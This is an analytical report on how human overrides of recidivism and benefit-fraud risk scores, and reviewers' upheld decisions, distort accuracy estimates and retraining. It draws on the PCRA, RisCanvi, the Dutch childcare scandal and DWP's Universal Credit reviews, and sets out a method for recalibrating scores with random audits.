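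Suppose a man scores 9, partly because of his drug use, and his officer then cites the drug use to move him from low/moderate to moderate. The officer has counted the drug use twice. Dana's reviewer would make the same mistake if he treated her claim as more suspicious because of the second household, which had already raised her score.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that officers may think the PCRA gives some problems too little weight. An officer could be right about that in a particular case. If someone overdosed last week, for example, an item about drug problems may not capture how serious the situation is. But an officer who thinks drug use should count for more in every case is proposing a different score, which the courts could test on past cases.

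### Did closer supervision prevent the arrests?

Cohen and colleagues conclude that overrides made the PCRA's predictions worse. But the people whom officers moved up also got closer supervision, which may have prevented some of their arrests. The officers could then have been right about the danger and still look wrong in the figures, because the arrests they expected did not happen. Unlike in a selective labels problem, everyone here has an outcome, but the officer's decision may have changed it.

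Overrides changed the supervision people received. In the 2016 study by Cohen and colleagues, people who scored low risk but whom officers moved to high risk had 3.1 contacts a month, almost as many as people who scored high risk. Among all low scorers, 55 percent of those with an override received treatment through the probation office's contracts, compared with 10 percent of those without one.

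In reply, the 2020 study reports that the overall rate of new arrests was 15 percent under both the original and the changed levels, so overrides only moved the same cases into different categories. This does not answer the objection, because both rates count the same people and the same arrests. If officers move 100 people from low to high and 7 have a new arrest, the rate is 7 percent under either level. It would be the same even if closer supervision had prevented another 13 arrests.

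The researchers also matched people with and without overrides on their scores, age, sex, race and court district. At the same final level, those with overrides had less than half the odds of a new arrest. But this compares low scorers whom an officer moved to high with people who scored high. A gap would appear even if the officer had noticed nothing and the supervision had no effect.

The 2016 figures are more helpful, because they compare people with the same original level.

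| Original level | New arrest within a year, level unchanged | New arrest within a year, moved to high |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Low/moderate | 10.9% | 10.8% |
| Moderate | 21.0% | 21.0% |

If everyone whom officers moved up had belonged at the high level, where the arrest rate was 32 percent, supervision would have had to prevent almost nine in ten arrests among the low scorers and about a third among the moderate ones. It would have had to offset the extra danger in each group almost exactly, yet people who scored high had about as many contacts and their rate was still 32 percent. It is much more likely that officers overestimated the danger in most of these cases. Supervision may still have had a smaller effect. For example, if the low scorers would otherwise have had a rate of 6 percent, preventing nearly a third of their arrests would produce the same table.

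A randomised trial could separate the two explanations. When a supervisor approves moving someone up one level, the court would randomly assign that person either to the closer supervision or to the level they scored. Suppose that 7 percent of people with the same scores and no override are arrested again.

| Rate if supervised at the scored level | Rate if supervised more closely | What it would mean |
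|---|---|---|
| 7% | 7% | The officers noticed no extra danger, and supervision made no difference |
| 11% | 7% | The officers were right, and supervision prevented arrests |
| 11% | 11% | The officers were right, but supervision made no difference |
| 7% | 4% | The officers noticed no extra danger, but supervision helped anyway |

The existing data contain only the middle column, so they cannot distinguish the first two rows. Telling 7 percent from 11 percent reliably would take about 800 people in each group. That is feasible in a system where officers made 6,851 discretionary overrides of low scorers in five years. The trial should leave out anyone who has made a specific threat.

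Without running an experiment, the courts could compare people who scored 9 with people who scored 10. Their risk is nearly the same, but those who scored 10 get closer supervision, so a sudden drop in arrests at 10 points would suggest that closer supervision reduces arrests. The comparison would show the effect only for people near that cut-off, who may respond differently from someone who scored 2.

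### Similar results in Canada and Ohio

Researchers have found much the same pattern with other tools. Several Canadian studies tested the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI) or its version for young people. Frechette and Lussier (2021) write in *Betting Against the Odds* that the tool's designers gave statistics priority over clinical judgement but let practitioners change a person's category in certain circumstances. Cohen and colleagues summarise studies by Wormith and colleagues, Schmidt and colleagues, and Guay and Parent.

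| Study | People | Share overridden | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wormith and colleagues, 2012 | 26,150 adults | 35.1% for sex offences, 15.1% for others | Mostly up |
| Schmidt and colleagues, 2016 | 388 young people | 74% for sex offences, 41.6% for others | All up |
| Guay and Parent, 2018 | 3,646 adults | 6.5% | 144 down, 93 up |

In all three studies, the changed levels predicted reoffending less well than the original ones. A further study by Wormith and colleagues found the same for Aboriginal and non-Aboriginal people. In Ohio, McCafferty studied 11,008 young people and found overrides in 7 percent of cases, with large differences between counties. Prediction was slightly worse after overrides, but the difference could be due to chance.

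In Guay and Parent's study, most overrides lowered the person's risk level, and the predictions still got worse, so excessive caution can't be the only problem with overrides. But only 237 people in the study had an override, and supervision could distort this result too. If officers supervised people less closely after lowering their risk level, some may have reoffended for that reason.

### Catalonia's prisons

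Prisons in Catalonia, Spain, have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009. Psychologists, social workers and other staff interview each prisoner and fill in up to 43 items, and the software proposes a risk level of low, medium or high. According to an Eticas audit cited by Euronews (2024), the tool had directly affected about 7,713 people as of 2022. Staff should repeat the assessment every six months but often don't. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents had no risk assessment* (2025) reports that 79 percent of the prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid assessment at the time.

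Catalonia gives the override to a separate group of staff. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, about 750 people work with the tool, and about 100 of them are "validators" who decide whether the proposed level fits the information their colleagues entered. One senior official estimated that the validators' level matched the algorithm's in at least 95 percent of cases, which implies an override rate of 5 percent or less. That estimate leaves out informal changes. In *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024), prison staff said they sometimes "compensate" for a high value on one item with a low value on another, so that the final score matches what they think the person deserves.

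*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) cites the same user study as evidence that risk assessments are most accurate when trained professionals follow a structured method and can overrule the model. This claim seems to contradict the American and Canadian results, but the study supports it only weakly.

Participants estimated the risk of violent reoffending for eleven fictionalised prisoners, then saw a model's prediction and could revise their own. The 68 specialists, who included data scientists and students as well as prison professionals, raised their average AUC from 0.64 to 0.71. This made them more accurate than members of the public, and the most accurate people in the study, but no more accurate than the model, which scored about 0.75 on the same cases. The gap between the specialists and the model is too small to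 mean much, because only three of the eleven prisoners had reoffended. The AUC therefore depends on just 24 pairs of a reoffender and a non-reoffender, and ranking one more pair correctly would raise it by about 0.04.

Like many of the experiments Green cites, the study showed participants only the items the model used, so it could not test whether the staff's extra knowledge helps. A fairer test would also give professionals the interview notes and compare three sets of predictions: the model's, the professionals' own, and those they make after seeing the model's.

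### When equally good models disagree

Singh and Castillo also asked how much a prisoner's label depends on which model the administration chooses. Using records of 17,542 releases, they built 78 scoring models that gave the items different weights but were about equally accurate. They applied these models to people released in 2019. Two models picked at random gave the same person the same label 91 percent of the time, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70 percent of people. The rest, whose label depended on the model used, were mostly close to the threshold.

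This shows that the score deserves less deference when someone is near a threshold. An official who changes that person's label may only be choosing what another good model would have chosen. That reasoning does not justify moving someone from the lowest level to the highest.

For the disputed cases, Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest risk that any of the models assigns. They base this rule on the legal principle of resolving doubt in the defendant's favour. Of the people released in 2019, 29 percent returned to prison for a new crime within five years. For every 1,000 releases, the published error rates imply the following.

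| | One model fitted to the same data | Lowest-risk rule |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled a risk but did not return | 305 | 197 |
| Labelled safe but returned | 49 | 90 |

The rule spares 108 people a wrong label but misses 41 more who later return to prison, a trade-off the administration can see before adopting it. It is in effect a policy override that moves people down, and it requires no discretion from officials. Nobody has yet tested how prison staff would use it.

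### Writing the rule

An agency writing such a rule has to decide which reasons justify an override. The American figures suggest that it should ask officers to name a fact not included in the score and explain how that fact changes the risk.

| Reason an officer might give | What the rule could require |
|---|---|
| "He has a history of drug problems" | Refuse the override, because the score already includes it |
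| "He lost his job yesterday" | Update the item and compute the score again |
| "His electronic tag needs weekly checks" | Give the officer more time for the case and leave the level alone |
| "She has a severe mental illness" | Record a policy override, so that the agency can test the whole class |
| "He has threatened his former partner" | Allow a discretionary override |

In the 2020 study, about 36 percent of the overrides that officers classified as discretionary under the federal rules belonged in a policy category, judging by the reasons the officers gave. An agency evaluating its policy on mental illness would miss the misclassified mental illness cases unless someone reclassified them.

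The federal courts already required a supervisor to approve every override, yet almost all overrides still moved people to a higher level, and officers often justified them with factors the score had already counted. The supervisor needs a specific question to answer, such as which new fact the officer has found.

Some agencies may prefer to cap the override rate. Cohen and colleagues report that developers of such tools have suggested overriding no more than 10 percent of assessments, and perhaps only 2 or 3 percent, but nobody has worked out the best rate. A fixed cap ignores how often the score is wrong. If officers can spot a real error in 8 percent of cases, a cap of 3 percent forces them to leave most of those errors uncorrected. It is safer to treat a high override rate as a reason to examine a sample of overrides. The agency could also limit how far one override can move someone,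 since the policy that sent people straight to the top level did the most damage to the ranking.

Banning overrides would probably lead staff to make them covertly. Cohen and colleagues warn that officers might alter the items to get the level they want, and the Catalan staff who "compensate" already do this even though they can override openly.

Upward and downward overrides need separate rules because officers, like bail judges, risk more blame for leniency than for harshness. Castillo Ocaranza, who co-wrote both Catalan studies, says RisCanvi's ratings too tend to be more lenient than those of prison staff.

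The few downward overrides in the 2020 study appear to have worked fairly well. Officers moved 175 people down to the low level, mostly from low/moderate, and 9.7 percent of them had a new arrest within two years. Among everyone who had scored low/moderate and received a discretionary override, the rate was 20.6 percent. Closer supervision can't explain the difference, because people at the low level are supervised less. The 9.7 percent represents only about 17 people, so the result justifies testing more downward overrides but not encouraging them everywhere.

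An upward override restricts someone's freedom, so the officer should tell the person the reason and let them answer it. The override could also expire after a few months unless the officer renews it. The federal policy on sex offences relied on officers to move people down later, whereas an expiry date would move them down by default. Oregon requires a full LS/CMI assessment and a case plan for anyone whom an approved override moves up to medium or high risk, under a regulation reproduced in *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025).

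The rule must also set which risk level counts after an override. Singh and Castillo cite reports from Catalonia that prosecutors opposed release by quoting prisoners' original high scores, even though staff had lowered the risk levels and given their reasons. The agency should keep the original score so that it can check its officials' work, but any file it sends to a court should put the official's level first and give the reason for the change beside the original score.

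## Why overrides and upheld decisions mislead a model retrained on them

The reason a reviewer records for an override can help the agency find faults in its score. If forty reviewers in a year pay claimants like Dana because a previous tenant never reported moving out, the fault is probably in the address records or in the weight the model gives them.

An agency also needs to update its score because populations and rules change. Suppose Dana's agency built its model when 10 percent of claims contained a serious error, and the share has since fallen to 5 percent. If the remaining errors look like the old ones, a claim scored at 30 percent now has about a 17 percent chance of containing one. At the threshold, the agency used to hold just over two clean claims for every bad one, and it now holds about five. The ranking is unaffected, so the AUC does not reveal the problem. If the rules change,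 for example so that a lodger no longer counts as a second household, the ranking gets worse too.

Reviewers' decisions make the existing score look better than it is when every upheld decision is treated as an error found and every override as a false alarm. Retraining the model on them each year seems the obvious remedy because the records are recent, plentiful and free.

### One thousand flagged claims

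Suppose the agency's score flags 1,000 claims, of which 700 contain an error and 300 do not. Reviewers clear 60 of the 300 correct claims and 35 of the 700 incorrect ones.

| | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer upholds the flag | 665 | 240 | 905 |
| Reviewer clears the claim | 35 | 60 | 95 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The agency's analysts can see only the last column. Reviewers upheld 905 of the 1,000 flags, so the flag appears to be right 90.5 percent of the time, but the true figure is 70 percent. If the analysts retrain the model on these decisions, 275 of the 1,000 training labels will be wrong, with 240 honest claims labeled as confirmed errors and 35 incorrect claims labeled as honest.

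Collecting more data would not help. With a million flagged claims and the same reviewers, the flag would still appear to be 90.5 percent right. The wrong labels do not cancel out, because most of them agree with the old score.

Retraining does the most damage when the score repeats the same error. Suppose 100 of the 300 honest claims were flagged because of an outdated address record, as Dana's was, and reviewers overturn 20 of those flags. The training data then record 80 of the 100 claims as wrong, although none were. A second household therefore falsely appears to be a strong sign of a wrong claim in the data used to retrain the model.

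An analyst can still use the overrides to decide what to investigate, but not to determine how often the score is wrong. Reviewers cleared 20 percent of the claims with outdated addresses but only about 8 percent of the other flagged claims, which is a good reason to investigate the address records.

Automation bias makes the problem worse. In the next table, the share of wrong flags that reviewers catch varies, while their mistaken clearances stay at 35.

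| Share of wrong flags caught | Flags upheld | How often the flag appears right | Wrong flags recorded as confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 965 | 96.5% | 300 |
| 20% | 905 | 90.5% | 240 |
| 50% | 815 | 81.5% | 150 |
| 80% | 725 | 72.5% | 60 |
| 100% | 665 | 66.5% | 0 |

The score is equally accurate in every row, but it looks better the less carefully reviewers check it, and it would look perfect if they upheld everything. An agency that judged its model by how often reviewers upheld it would see an apparent improvement after cutting the time allowed per claim. Retraining can then leave even fewer overrides to learn from next year, if the new model gives claims like Dana's higher scores and reviewers trust high scores more.

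Even the last row slightly understates the flag's accuracy, because reviewers who catch every wrong flag still clear 35 claims that contained errors. To estimate how often the flag is right, the agency needs to know how often reviewers uphold wrong flags and how often they clear correct ones, and its decision records contain neither rate.

### Other faults in the record

The 1,000 claims leave out everyone the model did not flag. Suppose the agency paid another 9,000 claims without checking them, and 450 contained errors. If the training data treat all 9,000 as correct, the model learns to treat whatever the 450 have in common as a sign that a claim is correct. If the analysts leave the 9,000 out, the model learns only from claims that resemble the ones it already flags. The agency does not know which unflagged claims contain errors because it did not check them, just as a court cannot observe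 what defendants would have done if the judge had released them instead of keeping them in jail.

A reviewer may lawfully override a score to prevent an eviction, even if the score is correct. If the training data record that override as a false alarm, the model may learn that claims with an eviction notice are less likely to contain an error.

Reviewers also differ in how often they override flags. Suppose two offices each receive 500 flagged claims, and the flag is right 70 percent of the time in both. The first office clears 150 claims and the second clears 10. Based on these decisions, the flag appears to be right 70 percent of the time in the first office and 98 percent in the second. A model retrained on them that uses postcodes could give higher scores to everyone who lives near the stricter office, although the claimants are no different.

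A check can also change what the person does later. Suppose 100 claimants with similar records often forget to report a pay rise. The agency phones 80 of them, chosen at random, and 8 of those later make an error. Of the 20 it does not phone, 10 make one. The records show 18 errors among 100 people, so a retrained model gives such claimants a score of 18 percent. That score is low because the phone calls prevented errors. If the agency stops phoning these claimants because they look fairly safe, about half will make an error.

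*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) tested whether language models account for this last problem when they write the code for a prediction model. The study gave tasks in child welfare, healthcare and employment to 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In the child-welfare task, the intended target was the risk to a child if nobody investigated, but the data also included children whose families had received an investigation and services. Without a hint, none of the first six models tested accounted for the problem in its child-welfare or healthcare code. Five newer models did so in 23 percent of their child-welfare answers and 2 percent of their healthcare answers.

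In 57 percent of the newer models' child-welfare answers, the explanation acknowledged the problem but the code did not solve it. An agency official who read only the explanation would have been wrongly reassured. When the prompt specified the target, the necessary assumption and the method, 99 to 100 percent of answers were suitable. An agency that asks a language model to retrain its score therefore has to state what the score should predict and have someone check the code.

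### How extra checks produce extra recorded errors

These faults can combine into a loop in which an agency checks one group more, records more errors there and then again checks that group more. Suppose tenants in old buildings and tenants in new ones each submit 10,000 claims, and 10 percent of each group's claims contain an error. Last year the agency happened to check 600 claims from old buildings and 400 from new ones, chosen at random within each group, and found 60 and 40 errors. If the training data treat unchecked claims as correct, the recorded error rates are 0.6 and 0.4 percent, which makes tenants in old buildings look one and a half times as risky.

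If the agency divides next year's 1,000 checks in proportion to those rates, it will find 60 and 40 errors again, and the false difference will persist. If it instead checks the riskier-looking group first, all 1,000 checks will go to old buildings. The agency will find 100 real errors there and none in new buildings, and a manager could present that as proof that the model works.

In this example, an analyst could expose the mistake by dividing the number of errors by the number of checks, which gives 10 percent for both groups. That works only because the agency chose claims at random within each group and the checks were accurate. If reviewers expect errors in old buildings and wrongly uphold more flags there, the error rate per check will rise too.

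The best-known formal work on this loop is a 2018 paper on police patrols by Danielle Ensign and colleagues. In its simple model, an officer visits one of two neighbourhoods each day, and the chance of visiting each depends on how many crimes officers have already found there. If officers find a crime on 11 percent of visits to one neighbourhood and 10 percent of visits to the other, the first eventually gets almost all the patrols, although dividing them in proportion to crime would give it about 52 percent. If the rates are equal, early luck largely determines the split.

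*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) used real crime data from Baltimore to simulate PredPol, a commercial prediction system, and two versions of a method that maps crime hotspots. Unequal treatment sometimes subsided and then intensified again as the pattern of discovered and reported crime changed, whereas in Ensign's model it had grown steadily. At the level of neighbourhoods, though, it kept rising in most scenarios.

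PredPol was generally fairer and more accurate on average than the hotspot maps, but its bias grew faster on most measures. The hotspot map that used a longer history changed much more slowly. An agency that tests models only once, before using them, could therefore choose the one that will deteriorate fastest. These results come from simulations of policing in one city, so a benefit agency can't use them to predict how quickly its own score would change.

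Doing more checks doesn't necessarily end the feedback loop. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) proves this for a different problem, in which an organisation compares versions of a service using automated scores and has people audit some of the cases. If the scores determine which cases are audited, and the analyst ignores this, the estimate can settle on a wrong value however many audits are done. The theorem shows only that this can happen, but it means an agency can't assume that enough checking will eventually correct its data regardless of how it chooses the cases.

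Checks can also affect who applies. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a "sampling feedback loop", in which a system's decisions change how many people from each group remain in the population it handles, in the extreme case until one group disappears. In a benefit system, repeated requests for documents could lead some tenants in old buildings to stop claiming. If honest claimants give up sooner than dishonest ones, the error rate among the remaining tenants will rise. The checks will then have made the model's high risk scores for these tenants more accurate by driving honest claimants away.

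### The Dutch childcare benefits model

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax administration's benefits office used a model from 2013 to score applications, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority reported that the model was self-learning and used examples of applications that the office had classed as correct or incorrect. Until October 2018, its inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

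The authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. To receive the benefit, parents had to live in the country lawfully but did not need to be Dutch. In December 2021 the authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for this and other uses of nationality.

The model was therefore trained with past staff decisions as labels, and there are good reasons to distrust them. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that the benefits office had applied the law on an all-or-nothing basis. Parents who could not prove that they had paid a small part of their childcare costs often had to repay the entire benefit. Under such a rule, an official could class an application as incorrect because of one missing receipt, giving it the same label as a deliberate fraud.

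Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) adds that officials who reviewed high-scoring applications received no explanation of the score. Officials who do not know why an application was flagged will find it hard to clear the applicant, and if they search a complicated file for long enough, they may well find a missing document. Amnesty also warned of a discriminatory loop. If the model sent more non-Dutch applicants for review, officials would find more mistakes among them, and those results could make nationality look like a better predictor than it was.

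These reports show that officials' past assessments shaped the model, but they do not measure how many labels were wrong or how much the loop changed the scores. The model was also only one part of the scandal. Officials harmed many families by investigating whole childcare agencies and treating every parent who used one as a suspect.

### The Universal Credit trial

IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported on 19 November 2026 that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that helps choose which Universal Credit claims to review. In these reviews, which are part of a programme called Targeted Case Review, an agent asks the claimant for evidence, usually interviews them by phone and arranges for any wrong payment to be corrected. Claimants have two weeks to send the evidence, and the department may suspend their payments if they miss the deadline.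 The department says that its staff will make every decision and that some of the model's criteria must stay confidential.

Neither IBTimes UK nor the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) identifies the data used to train this model. The National Audit Office described a model in development that would help detect and correct fraud and error in Universal Credit claims, which may be the one on trial. According to the same report, the department feeds the results of officials' reviews back into its older model, which checks requests for advances. The department could plausibly do the same with Targeted Case Reviews, but nothing published so far confirms this.

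Only 21 percent of reviews identify a payment error, according to the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group cited by IBTimes UK. DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) gives the same figure, with 243,600 incorrect claims among 1,149,940 reviews completed by March 2025. The department selected those claims using simple rules or at random, so the 21 percent does not measure how well the new model works.

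The figure includes people who were receiving too little as well as too much, and it relies on what agents typed into the system. It also combines years in which the share of reviewed claims with errors fell, from 32 percent in 2022/23 to 24 percent in 2023/24 and 20 percent in 2024/25. According to CPAG's *DWP's Targeted Case Review*, the department originally assumed a fairly constant rate of about 30 percent. A model fitted to the first year's reviews would probably have overestimated risk in the third year, though part of the fall may reflect which claims the department chose to review as the programme grew.

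In 2024/25, targeted reviews found errors less often than random checks did, although targeting is meant to find more. Errors appeared in 24 percent of the random sample of claims that the department checks for its annual statistics. The department told the National Audit Office that the figures are hard to compare, because the random sample counts any error of 10p or more while targeted reviews look for larger ones. It also says that targeting finds around 12 percentage points more error. Both statements could be true, but outsiders can't check them without figures that count the same errors in both groups.

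If the department trains its model on these reviews, the labels should be much better than those in the example of 1,000 flagged claims. Each agent completes about one review a day and asks for evidence, so a recorded error is usually more reliable than a click on "confirm". The missing records would still be a problem, because most reviews cover claims that the old rules selected and would give the model few examples of errors those rules were not designed to find. The random reviews would help if the department kept them separate and used enough of them.

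The department's equality analysis found that people with certain protected characteristics, such as age or disability, are overrepresented in the reviews. According to the National Audit Office, the department's explanation is that some of these groups are likely to have higher error rates. If the evidence for those higher rates comes from the random sample, the explanation is reasonable. If it comes from earlier targeted reviews, the department may be in a loop, using the results of extra checks to justify more of them.

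The older model for advances shows why officials' decisions are hard to interpret even when the officials can't see the score. By DWP's figures, the model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals. Refusal rates after referral were equal, which could mean the model found real fraud equally well in both groups. It could also mean officials hid the model's mistakes by wrongly refusing more non-UK nationals, perhaps because their documents were harder to verify.

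The Administrative Fairness Lab told IBTimes UK that the department's earlier tools had disproportionately flagged disabled, older and non-UK claimants. The advances model does not support the claim about disability. It referred people who reported an illness only 0.37 times as often as others, although a reported illness is not the same as a disability.

In October 2026 a member of Parliament asked the department how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year and what proportion were upheld. The department gave no figures and replied that it does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). This answer is compatible with the trial, because a Targeted Case Review checks whether a payment is correct and becomes a fraud matter only if the agent refers it on. The proportion upheld would have shown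 Parliament only how often officials agreed with the models, which could be 90.5 percent for a model that is right 70 percent of the time.

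## Recalibrating a score with audits, overrides and appeals

To find out that only 70 percent of its flags are right, Dana's agency has to check claims that its reviewers have already decided, including those where they upheld the flag. It can then use the results to correct the score. Overrides and appeals can't replace these checks, but they show the agency which faults to look for. The work goes in this order:

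1. Record each score, decision and reason at the time.
2. Sort overrides and successful appeals by cause, and send each kind to someone who can fix it.
3. Check a random sample of decisions, including upheld ones.
4. Adjust the scores to match what the checks found.
5. Test the new scores on different groups of claimants.
6. Record the change and reopen past cases that the fault may have affected.

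### What to record

| What to record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The score and recommendation as the reviewer saw them | Analysts may compare the decision with a score that changed later |
| The model version and the data it used | Nobody can tell which decisions a faulty version affected |
| The reviewer's first judgement, if the agency asks for one before showing the score | Genuine agreement looks the same as deference |
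| The final decision, a coded reason and the document relied on | Forty overrides with one cause look like forty unrelated ones |
| The later outcome, its date and how the agency learned of it | Analysts can't separate random checks from those the score prompted |

Scores often change after a decision. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Federal Post Conviction Risk Assessment Research Compendium* (2018) reports that nearly two-fifths of people rated high risk on the PCRA, the federal probation score, had moved to a lower level by their next assessment. If a file keeps only the new score, an officer who followed a different, older score will appear to have overridden the new one.

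The agency should also store what appeared on the screen. For some reports, hotline staff in Allegheny County see the words "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). Researchers found that staff had rerun the tool with slightly different data to work out how it calculated scores. An analyst who has only a record of the last run can't tell which score influenced the worker.

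The last row of the table is easy to neglect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that validation studies of court risk scores often pay too little attention to what produced the recorded outcomes.

### Sending each override to its remedy

| What a reviewer might write | Kind of override | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| "The other household moved out three years ago" | Data error | Correct the record, compute the score again and search for similar records |
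| "The lodger is her carer, and the form doesn't ask about that" | Missing fact | Add a question, then test whether it improves the score |
| "She would be evicted before we finished checking" | Policy exception | Write or change a rule, and leave the model alone |
| "Large deposits are normal for people in seasonal work" | Disagreement with the score | Test the model on seasonal workers' claims with known answers |

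The agency can sort successful appeals in the same way. Counting them is a poor way to estimate how often decisions are wrong, because most people don't appeal, but a single appeal can reveal a fault that affects thousands of claims.

Adding a missing fact to the score does not always improve it. Federal probation officers already rate 15 items that don't count towards the PCRA score. Researchers found that including them brought a negligible improvement, so the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts saw no reason to add them. A fact such as a threat against a former partner may also be decisive in one case but too rare for a model to learn from. The agency should leave such facts to reviewers.

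### Auditing upheld and overridden decisions

Of the 1,000 flagged claims, reviewers upheld the flag on 905 and overrode it on 95. In the simplest audit, auditors draw 200 of the 1,000 at random and check them fully. If they find that 140 of those flags were right, the estimate for all 1,000 is 70 percent, and the true share is probably between about 64 and 76 percent.

Only about 19 of those 200 claims would be overrides. If 7 of those 19 flags proved right, the share of all overridden flags that were right could be roughly 20 to 60 percent. An agency that also wants to judge its overrides should sample them separately. In this example, the agency checks all 95 overrides and 200 of the upheld flags.

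| | Upheld | Overridden |
|---|---|---|
| All flags | 905 | 95 |
| Flags audited | 200 | 95 |
| Flags found right | 147 | 35 |
| Share found right | 73.5% | 36.8% |

The analyst then weights each share by how common that kind of decision is:

0.905 × 0.735 + 0.095 × 0.368 = 0.70

Overrides make up almost a third of the audit but less than a tenth of all flags. Adding the columns would therefore understate the share of flags that are correct, at 182 out of 295, or 62 percent.

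The same audit shows that reviewers caught only about 60 of the 300 wrong flags.

Auditors should not see the score or the reviewer's decision, and they need evidence, such as Dana's lease, that does not come from the same faulty records. A second auditor should repeat some of the checks independently to show how often the auditors are wrong.

### Adjusting the score

Suppose the agency had already retrained its model on reviewers' decisions, so that the scores of these 1,000 claims average 90.5 percent. To lower the average to 70 percent, an analyst can shift every score by the same amount on the log-odds scale. The odds are the chance of an error divided by the chance of no error, so a score of 80 percent has odds of 4. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Shifting scores on this scale keeps them between 0 and 100 percent.

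shift = ln(0.70 / 0.30) − ln(0.905 / 0.095) = 0.847 − 2.254 ≈ −1.41

This divides the odds by about 4.1. For a score of 80 percent, the odds fall from 4 to 0.98, and the new score is about 49 percent.

| Old score | New score |
|---|---|
| 99% | 96% |
| 95% | 82% |
| 80% | 49% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 35% (Dana) | 12% |

With the threshold still at 30 percent, the agency would now hold only claims that used to score about 64 percent or more. Dana would get her rent. But a neighbour whose outdated address record had pushed his score to 75 percent would now score 42 percent, so the agency would still hold his claim.

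The new scores are only as certain as the audit behind them. If the true share of flags that are right is 64 percent, an old score of 80 percent should become 43 percent, and if it is 76 percent, the score should become 57 percent. The formula is only approximate when scores vary. If half the claims scored 99 percent and half 82 percent, a shift of −1.41 would lower the average only to 74 percent. The analyst would need to try larger downward shifts until the average matched the audit, at about −1.70.

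One shift isn't enough if the scores are too extreme. Suppose claims scored at 90 percent contain errors 75 percent of the time, and claims scored at 10 percent do so 25 percent of the time. Lowering all the scores would make the low ones even worse. Slope recalibration multiplies the log-odds by a number, here 0.5, which moves 90 percent to 75 and 10 percent to 25. Analysts usually estimate a shift *a* and a slope *b* together:

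new log-odds = *a* + *b* × old log-odds

Isotonic recalibration assumes only that a higher score never means a lower risk. The analyst sorts the audited claims by score and replaces the scores with the error rates found, merging neighbouring groups when the higher-scoring group has the lower error rate. For example, if 50 percent of claims scored in the 60s contain errors and 45 percent of an equal number scored in the 70s do, the method gives both groups 47.5 percent. It can correct more complicated patterns than a shift and slope can, but it needs many more audited claims to avoid copying chance variation.

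Group-wise recalibration makes a separate correction for each group. In the example, 100 of the flagged claims had an outdated address record and contained no errors. Of the other 900, 700 (78 percent) contained errors. Shifting all the scores by the same amount, to an average of 70 percent, leaves the scores for claims with outdated addresses much too high and the rest too low. Correcting each group separately would help, but fixing the address records would be better.

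### Checking groups and reopening old cases

The agency should compare predicted and actual errors for each group before it uses the new scores, because scores that are right on average can still be wrong for many people. Researchers made this kind of comparison for the PCRA. A given score meant about the same chance of a new arrest for Black and white people, but the tool overestimated the risk for women and people over 40 and underestimated it for people aged 25 or younger.

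A group-wise correction would give a woman a lower predicted risk than a man with the same answers. That might be more accurate, but discrimination law may not allow officials to use it. An agency can compare the groups without correcting their scores, and should take legal advice before making a correction. It may also need to audit extra cases from smaller groups. If 20 of the 200 audited flags concern disabled claimants, the margin of error for them is about 20 percentage points.

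The agency then records what it changed, when and on what evidence. It should keep the old version so that it can find other people the fault may have harmed, such as those with an outdated address record. After the shift, it can also review claims that scored between 30 and 64 percent, since it would no longer hold them.

A lower score doesn't prove that an earlier decision was wrong, so an official has to reconsider the evidence in each case. The agency should start with people who are still without money.

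### Learning from reviewers without copying their mistakes

Even after an audit, an agency has many more reviewers' decisions than cases where the right answer has been checked. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) propose using decisions as labels only where officials consistently agree. They were concerned that recorded outcomes can be too narrow. For example, the Allegheny tool predicts whether a child will be removed from home, but a child can be at risk and need help without needing to be removed.

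Usually only one official decides each case, so the researchers can't directly observe whether officials agree. They train a model to predict officials' decisions and select the cases where it assigns a probability of at least 95 percent to one decision. They then calculate how each prediction would change if one official's decisions counted slightly more, and drop cases where the prediction depends on only a few officials. They label the remaining cases with the officials' decision and all other cases with the recorded outcome.

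De-Arteaga and colleagues tested this on 46,544 calls to the Allegheny hotline. Their model predicted removals about as well as a model trained only on removals, and it was better at identifying families who were later offered services or whose allegations investigators confirmed. The test covered only families that staff had chosen to investigate, because the others had no recorded outcome.

The method assumes that officials who agree are right, which their decisions alone cannot confirm. In a simulation with emergency patients, the mixed labels raised the AUC from 0.80 to 0.86 when the simulated staff were good at recognising some kinds of patient. When all the staff turned away every woman, the AUC fell to 0.60, and the gap between the shares of men and women the model selected changed by 59 percentage points, compared with 10 to 21 points under less extreme bias. De-Arteaga and colleagues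 suggest treating a large change in this gap as a warning, though it does not prove bias.

The assumption is riskier when officials can see a score. The hotline calls in the test dated from 2010 to 2014, before the county had its tool, so staff could not have been copying it. If Dana's reviewers upheld 96 of every 100 flags caused by old address records, an agency using the method could mistake their deference for expertise. It should use only judgements that reviewers made before seeing the score. It will still learn little from overrides like Dana's, because a decision that depends on a lease missing from the model's data is hard to predict and will rarely pass the 95 percent test.

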